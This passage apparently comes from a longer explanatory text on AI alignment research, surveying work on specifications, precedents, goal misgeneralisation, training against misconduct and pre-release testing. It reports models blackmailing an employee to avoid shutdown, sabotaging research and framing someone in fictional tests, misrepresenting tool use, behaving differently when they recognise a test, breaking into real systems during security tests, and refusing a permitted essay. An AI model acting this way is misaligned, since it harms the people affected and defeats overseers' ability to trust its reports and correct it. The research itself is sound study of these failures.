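4. Ask a language model which answer each principle favours in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there, and compare the results with the people's choices.
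5. Discard principles that match no more choices than they contradict, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the few with the largest surplus of matches.

To test the finished list, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked the model to choose between the answers in each pair. The reconstruction score is the percentage of these choices that match the original ones.

Language models agree with most human choices without being given any principles, so a high score on ordinary preferences is weak evidence that extracted principles work. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in one data set, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. They extracted principles from 65 reversed choices and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the unseen choices with the principles and 27% without them. With about five times as many choices, the figures were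 61% and 34%. The extracted principles therefore generalised to new choices from the same source.

An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles. The score therefore depends on both the principles and the model that applies them.

A high score also does not show that people chose for the reasons on the list. In one collection of conversations, a principle favouring overly long answers matched 57% of the choices it applied to. Few people probably want needless length, but longer answers may contain more information or look more careful. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may explain the same choices equally well. They advise reading the principles as clues to possible biases in the data, which seems the safest use for them.

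Principles that fit one set of choices may fail on another. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in one set but only 41% in a second, where the opposite principle would have done better. The two sets came from different people discussing different topics, so this is an ordinary case of distribution shift.

In very small samples, irrelevant principles can also fit every choice by chance. The researchers extracted principles for two individual users, one of whom had made only nine choices, too few to hold any back for testing. If a program tries 400 irrelevant principles, each with an independent 50% chance of matching any given choice, the chance that at least one matches all nine is about 54%. Even if the user recognises herself in the result, she should test it on new pairs before relying on it.

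### Who decides when principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that a list of principles leaves a great deal of discretion to annotators, the people or programs that choose the better of two answers. The paper distinguishes three situations. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, principles favour different answers. For example, a principle of helpfulness may favour "take an aspirin", while a principle of referring users to experts favours "see a doctor". In indifference, no principle favours either answer.

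When the principles are in consensus, an annotator who follows them has no choice to make. In a conflict, she has to decide which principle matters more, and in indifference the principles give her no guidance. Adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create more conflicts. Buyl and colleagues compare the annotator's discretion with that of judges, drawing on H. L. A. Hart and on Ronald Dworkin, who held that principles have weight and have to be balanced against one another. Because of open texture, no list of principles can settle every case in advance, so some discretion will always remain.

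Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles on two large sets of human choices about safe answers. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers. When the principles agreed on an answer, annotators still chose the other answer 29% of the time in one set and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and warn that developers may point to admirable principles while the annotators' unexplained choices determine what a system learns.

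The general argument is convincing, but the 29% is weak evidence of arbitrariness. The annotators were not following these 21 principles, which the researchers had borrowed from another project. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to determine which answer each principle favoured. If it got one consensus in ten wrong, someone who followed the principles perfectly would appear to go against them 10% of the time. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is to be expected because GPT-4o had also determined the consensus. A consensus may also come from a single principle, with the other 20 favouring neither answer, and an annotator could reasonably reject that answer for a reason that isn't on the list.

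Discretion is not necessarily bad. If annotators tend to resolve conflicts between principles the same way, developers can record the pattern and decide whether they approve of it. Buyl and colleagues suggest estimating each annotator's priorities from which principle the annotator favors in each conflict, as chess ratings are estimated from game results.

### Testing a specification with invented conflicts

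The people who write a specification can look for such conflicts before a system encounters them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, automated the search. They began with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that another team had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They picked 150,000 pairs at random and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflicted. They also wrote versions in which the user strongly favoured one value. In one, the user wants a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving on computing costs, with no caveats.

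After removing unusable requests and near-duplicates, the researchers had more than 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each of the two values in the scenario. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, a level that six answers scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

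The researchers then examined whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. They used OpenAI's, which they described as the only detailed one available to the public, and tested five OpenAI models against it. Three language models judged whether each answer complied, and an answer failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

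| Scenarios | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five answers failed 4.6 times as often in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. In a finer comparison, the rate of all five failing rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

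If five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed because the principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts. One principle in the specification is to assume the user has good intentions, while others forbid dangerous help. If a user asks for information that has a legitimate use in research but could also do harm, refusing breaks the first principle and answering breaks the others. Stating which principle takes priority could fix this.

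The numbers are less precise than they look, because the judging models often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. One judge accepted a science curriculum that left out evolution because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because the omission was misleading. Counting a single judge's objection as a failure raises the share of scenarios in which all five answers failed from 9.7% to 49.4%, among the scenarios with the most disagreement. Some of that difference may come from unclear wording in the specification and some from careless judging.

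The percentages also do not estimate how often the specification fails in use. Zhang and colleagues paired values at random and made many users deliberately difficult, so the mix of cases differs greatly from that of real conversations. A developer could use the scenarios to identify possible conflicts, then check real records to see which ones arise.

Agreement among the models would be even weaker evidence. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judging models rated this as a violation of the specification, under which any topic is allowed and the assistant should present views from across the range of opinion. A reader could argue that the specification's principles about accuracy support the refusal. The five identical refusals don't show which reading is right, because the models may have learned the same habit from similar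 training, like the panels of models whose errors coincided.

Models can also agree because a rule is clear, even if the rule is bad. A specification that required every system to reveal users' secrets might produce high agreement. Answers that differ greatly in quality can also satisfy the same specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused, but only some offered other ways to stay safe. The judges passed them all, since the specification included little about what makes one refusal better than another.

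### Precedents instead of rules

A developer could keep the judged cases and decide new cases by comparing them with the old ones. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed collecting questions that people might ask an AI system and having experts identify the features that matter. Language models would then write variants of the questions, and members of the public would judge them. The resulting collection could guide a system directly, without anyone having to agree on a general rule.

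The idea comes from courts that follow precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a judge who starts with written rules and then looks at how earlier courts applied them. Each earlier case shows what the rule means for one set of facts. If the precedents support more than one answer, the judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy, and her decision becomes a new precedent. Caputo thinks AI systems face the same task when they apply general values to new requests.

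Precedents could help clarify vague principles, since twenty judged examples show what people mean by "harmful" more clearly than the word alone does. But a precedent contains facts and an outcome, and a later judge has to decide which facts mattered. Lawyers argue about this in public, and higher courts can correct mistakes. As Buyl and colleagues point out, legal precedents develop slowly, whereas an AI system can repeat a bad reading across millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

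Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang reported in 2025 that past decisions, or precedents, guided new ones more accurately than general rules did in most of the communities they studied. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how language models use the two parts of a precedent, its facts and its label. They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and travel insurance, and wrote 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave the model each request along with the policy and three past cases, which were copies of the request with a few details changed.

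One customer requested a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. When the record showed that three similar requests had been denied, the model denied this one in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to "approve", the model approved the request every time, and one of its explanations mentioned similar past cases.

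The table shows how often the model approved the 65 requests, depending on the facts of the past cases and the decisions recorded for them.

| Recorded decisions | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" made the model approve the new request more often, by about 42 percentage points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, the model approved the new request 26 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed both effects.

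One possible explanation is that a request from someone who played for three hours looks worse beside three customers who played for less than two. The model may be sensibly inferring what the request lacks, or clear cases may make a doubtful one seem weaker. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. But the facts had about the same effect on requests that human annotators would approve as on those they would deny, so they did not just correct the model's mistakes.

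The model approved fewer requests when shown accurate precedents, even when those precedents were approvals. It approved 55.1% of requests without any past cases, 44.1% when shown correctly approved cases, and 28.7% when shown correctly denied ones. Looking up past cases also changed the format of the task, which may account for part of the drop. Developers therefore can't assume that adding correct examples will leave a system's overall strictness unchanged.

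Recorded decisions had much more influence when the past cases closely resembled the new one. When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved approval by only 9 points, though their facts still moved it by 22 points in the opposite direction. In a repository full of close variants, one mistaken verdict may therefore affect the decisions in all similar cases. Having a model judge each stored case afresh before showing it seemed to remove much of the influence of wrong records, but it fell short of Yao and colleagues' preset target. Their requests were close calls about money, and they found smaller effects on clearer cases, so the results may not apply to moral questions.

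### Revising the specification as well as the system

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes using verdicts, principles and background knowledge together to make AI systems behave as people want. Developers already do something similar when they collect judgments on answers, write principles and test the results. But Brophy thinks they mostly adjust the system to fit the principles, whereas in wide reflective equilibrium they would also revise the principles. For instance, if a stress test showed that the principles forbade every acceptable answer, developers would rewrite them.

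Brophy hopes this would also make the principles more legitimate, because people could see why the developers had adopted them and how to challenge them. That is an advantage over a fixed list, and it fits well with Zhang and colleagues' method, which finds conflicts but leaves people to resolve them.

Different developers could still reach different equilibria. Brophy answers that we can compare them the way scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. This helps when a position depends on a false belief about the world, but less when two communities accept the same facts and disagree about whether honesty matters more than kindness.

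In AI development, the same family of language models may write the imagined cases, answer them, judge the answers and suggest changes to the principles. The cases, answers, judgments and principles could then be consistent with one another because they share the same mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by having people judge some of the cases without seeing the models' verdicts. They also need new cases after each revision, preferably from real conversations.

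## Training AI systems on imagined cases

A specification matters only if the AI system follows it. Developers try to ensure this mostly through training. They show a model many requests with good answers, or reward answers that comply, and adjust the model until it does better. The model then has to extend what it learned to requests that were not in its training. Many of the training cases about values are invented, as are many of the cases used to check the result.

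### Two aims that fit the same training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end had required the same moves during training, and the program had learned to go to the right-hand end.

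This is goal misgeneralisation. Two aims agree on all the training cases and part on new ones, and the system competently pursues the wrong one. The definition in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization*, doesn't assume that a system wants anything. A system's behaviour is consistent with an aim in some setting if it does well at that aim there. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, three things are true:

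1. The system could do the intended task, or could quickly learn to.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended aim.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other aim.

A program that gets stuck in the new setting does not count, and neither does one that learned from mistaken feedback. The rewards in CoinRun were correct every time. Similarly, a trainee who studies the counsellor's six cases might receive only correct feedback and still learn to disclose only dangers that come from the client, in which case she would keep silent about the bus driver.

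CoinRun's training levels varied in many ways, but the coin's position did not vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour in the new levels. But a few exceptions may not always be enough. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner. The program kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Minimally edited training examples have the same weakness if the edits never change a feature that matters.

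Sometimes the training cases do not show which aim is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The researchers could call this a mistake only by deciding afterwards that shape mattered more than colour.

Language models can make similar errors. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten sample conversations about sums with two unknowns each, such as *j* + *o* − 6. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first, although its instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values.

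Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem, so these are weak evidence of how common it is. They also suggested a possible example from a publicly available model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it did this because most of its training questions were innocent, and an informative answer to those was always a good one. But OpenAI had also told the people who ranked its answers to put helpfulness first, so the model may have learned exactly what they rewarded.

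*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples of systems learning a wrong aim only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems. It also pointed out that a wrong aim may look like ordinary incompetence. For example, a program that has learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours will just make bad diagnoses.

### Why success in training does not settle the aim

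Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple model of what training does when several ways of behaving, or policies, fit the training cases. The system follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and that policy earns an average reward *r*ᵢ in training. The system's average reward is then

*R* = sum, over all policies, of *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

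Training shifts the probabilities in whatever direction raises *R* fastest. Policies that earn less than the best one gradually disappear. If two policies both earn the highest reward, *r**, their relative probability changes as follows:

rate of change of ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × (*r** − *R*)

This is positive whenever the first policy starts out more likely than the second and some weaker policy remains. Training therefore widens the first policy's lead in probability, even though that lead has nothing to do with which policy is better. If one of the two would behave badly on new cases, whether training favors it depends on which policy was more likely at the start.

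Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model to show how badly this can turn out. They began each multiple-choice question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half of the first training examples, the answers came from "Alice", who answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. In the other half, they came from "Bob", who did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had led it to refuse them as Alice did.

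In another version, the tasks were labelled by year. A model trained on tasks marked 2025 performed poorly on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent cases would still find that it performed poorly on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these splits into the model, so their results show that such failures are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

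Better feedback would not remove the difficulty, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers developers who train a system to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge to be true. The system could learn an honest policy, which reports what the system believes, or a policy that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are always right in training, both policies earn the same reward, but they differ on questions the developers cannot check. The paper proves that no method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest policy.

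The proof assumes that training does not favour any of several equally capable systems. Real training may favour honest ones, perhaps because honesty is simpler than predicting a judge, and the theorem does not establish how likely each result is. But a model trained on a panel's moral verdicts faces the same two possibilities. It may learn to do what is right or what the panel would approve of, and the panel's own cases cannot show which it has learned.

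Shah and colleagues discuss training several models that all fit the cases and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This resembles the clinic's policy of referring unfamiliar cases to a colleague. However, requiring the models to be unanimous may send far too many cases to a person, and a case that all the models get wrong in the same way will not be sent.

### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

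In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working through a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then tried to train such behaviour out of its Claude models. Most of the experiments below used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

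The researchers first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. They had Claude write thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option, totaling 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on these responses reduced misconduct only to 15%.

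The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the scenario and the response. The new responses reached the same verdict as the earlier ones but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on responses generated with the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

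The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice produced test results as good as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the tests |
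|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss values, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals that discuss values, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The researchers produced the advice by dividing Claude's constitution into sections and generating a difficult request for each. Claude wrote the user's message, revised it, and drafted a response. It then compared the whole conversation with the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised misconduct to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

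The comparison between 15% and 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because both sets of responses refused the unethical option. But the plain refusals were typical of what the model already did in most runs, so it may have had little to learn from them. The extra instructions also encouraged openness and deference to people, which could have helped regardless of the reasoning. The final rewriting of the advice may have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations. So the experiments support training on carefully argued responses, but they do not show which part of the argument carries over to new cases.

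Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of the models' conduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like cases. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on test-like scenarios. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its test-like training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. These models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on test-like cases made the test less informative, as happens when a drafter revises her rule to fit the held-out cases.

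Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misconduct to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned from general text, and continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

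Two other experiments fit this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations made the model improve somewhat faster on the tests, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. Previously, the presence of tool descriptions had hardly varied in safety training, like the position of the coin.

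These results come from a developer's report on its own product, and the tests are themselves imagined cases. They show that training on one kind of imagined case can improve behaviour in a rather different kind, but they do not measure how often the models misbehave in real use. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the original tests does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere.

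### What models say they value and what they choose

Models trained on the constitution answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can describe the right values without applying them to itself, so asking for its principles is a risky way to test what it learned.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general statements with their choices in described situations. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and put each in ten different wordings. They then described specific situations and made the model choose between two options. The measure of deviation was

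*D* = |share of described situations in which the model follows a principle − share of general questions in which it endorses that principle|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings and follows it in half the situations, *D* is 0.4. *D* averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. In one set, the model is asked the general question of whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, it has to choose a partner while playing a man called Peter. Someone could believe that most people care more about looks without doing so personally. In another set, the model is asked whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and then whether a car should hit two people to save five. A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second may just be applying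 a threshold for how many deaths are acceptable to save five people. The question about stereotypes has a different flaw. The only options for an engineer are "he" and "she", so any answer may look like a stereotype.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and found that the answers a model can choose from matter a great deal. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by its answers. They ranked the values again by the model's choices in 3,000 described dilemmas, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

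When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the general questions, because the researchers excluded those answers and ranked only the clear preferences. When models could give such answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Those models declined to choose so often that the few remaining choices could not support a reliable ranking, so the low correlations do not show that the models contradicted themselves.

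A drafter who allows "I can't tell" as a verdict will often get more honest answers but fewer definite verdicts to fit a rule to. Mahajan and colleagues also tried giving each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before the dilemmas. The match between choices and ranking improved slightly for a few models and got worse for many others, including the Claude models. Telling a system what it values therefore does not reliably make it choose accordingly.

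Economists infer "revealed preferences" from what people actually buy. In both of these studies, the "revealed" preferences are choices about hypothetical situations. They show whether a model's general verdicts agree with its verdicts on specific cases, but the model could still act differently from both.

### Principles the model has not seen

A developer could teach a model to apply whatever principles it receives, instead of teaching it a fixed set. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted an answer, checked it against a list of principles and revised it if necessary. This worked without any training, apparently because models are better at noticing violations in a finished answer than at avoiding them while writing it.

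In a second paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained five models to do this checking by themselves. The training used 125 principles, such as being friendly or presenting information accessibly. Each training request came with a random selection of them, so a model could not do well by memorising one list. The researchers then tested the models on 16 principles left out of training, and on principles and requests from medicine and finance.

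Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which answers followed the principles better. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model to the original model with the same principles in its instructions.

| Principles used in the test | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out general principles | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| Finance | 51.5% | 82.4% |

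The held-out principles came from the same collection as the training ones, so medicine and finance are the harder test. The advantage was smaller there, and for one model in finance it could have been due to chance. Serious violations of the held-out principles also became rarer in all five models, but in medicine and finance the results varied more between models. The researchers checked the judge against 162 people on a sample of answers. Most people preferred the trained model in 85% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91%, so the judge may slightly overrate the trained model.

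This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on familiar principles would be. The skill is limited, though, like that of a new employee who checks each letter against the staff handbook. The method also has no explicit way to prioritise principles. When the researchers supplied deliberately harmful principles, both the original and the trained model gave harmful help in less than 1% of cases, so the training does not seem to have weakened resistance to bad instructions. All of these tests measured written answers rather than actions.

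### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied how well imagined tests predict real use by comparing the two at OpenAI. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

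They compared these predictions with two simpler ones. One came from OpenAI's usual tests, a collection of difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, they assumed that each kind of misconduct would be as common as with the previous model.

When the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult requests, which were chosen because they had once caused trouble, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers only the kinds of misconduct that the difficult requests test for. Across all kinds, the replays were right 84% of the time.

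Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave more accurate predictions than the difficult requests for six of nine kinds of misconduct. They were more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of 20 kinds, but no more accurate on average. Many rates had barely changed, which favoured that assumption, much as "no effect" had been hard to beat in forecasts about nudges. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, the replays were more accurate than that assumption for eight.

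The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from technical differences between the replay and the real service. When they corrected for these, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. The difference between old and new conversations therefore mattered less than how closely the replay matched the model's working conditions.

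Even a faithful replay can miss rare misconduct. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. By the 3/*n* bound, finding no disasters in that million would show only that the rate is at most three per million. Users may also ask a more capable model for new things, which old conversations cannot include. The main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, and it examined only one reply at a time.

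Outside researchers rarely have access to such records, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates of misconduct for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misconduct most connected with tools and independent work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it has few of the cases most relevant to those six kinds.

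### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They had GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and identify which were tests. They then searched the model's written reasoning during the conversations for remarks about being tested and for reasoning about how it was being overseen or scored. In the table of results, the first row covers all the traditional tests, including coding and mathematics, and the other two cover only tests for misconduct.

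| | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test by a separate copy of the model | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers oversight or scoring | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations. The traditional tests were often recognizable as tests because of their format, such as exam-style questions.

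A test that a model recognises shows only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. The rules "behave well" and "behave well during tests" agree on every case the model recognises as a test, so passing such tests cannot show which rule it learned. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of them. If it also mistakes about 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations. The tests therefore understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about 95, and adding more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

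That calculation assumes the worst case, since a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does. Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which way it is biased. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as a story, for example, some of the misconduct may have been closer to playing a part.

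Mistaking reality for a test is also dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. These incidents show that behaviour meant for a test can do real damage when the test is not properly isolated. They do not by themselves show which rule the agents had learned or how often they would behave this way in ordinary use.

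Imagined tests can still be useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge 15 models' replies to WildChat conversations and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings had 11 models in common and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know why. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, and be a poor measure of the rare disasters Petri was built to find.
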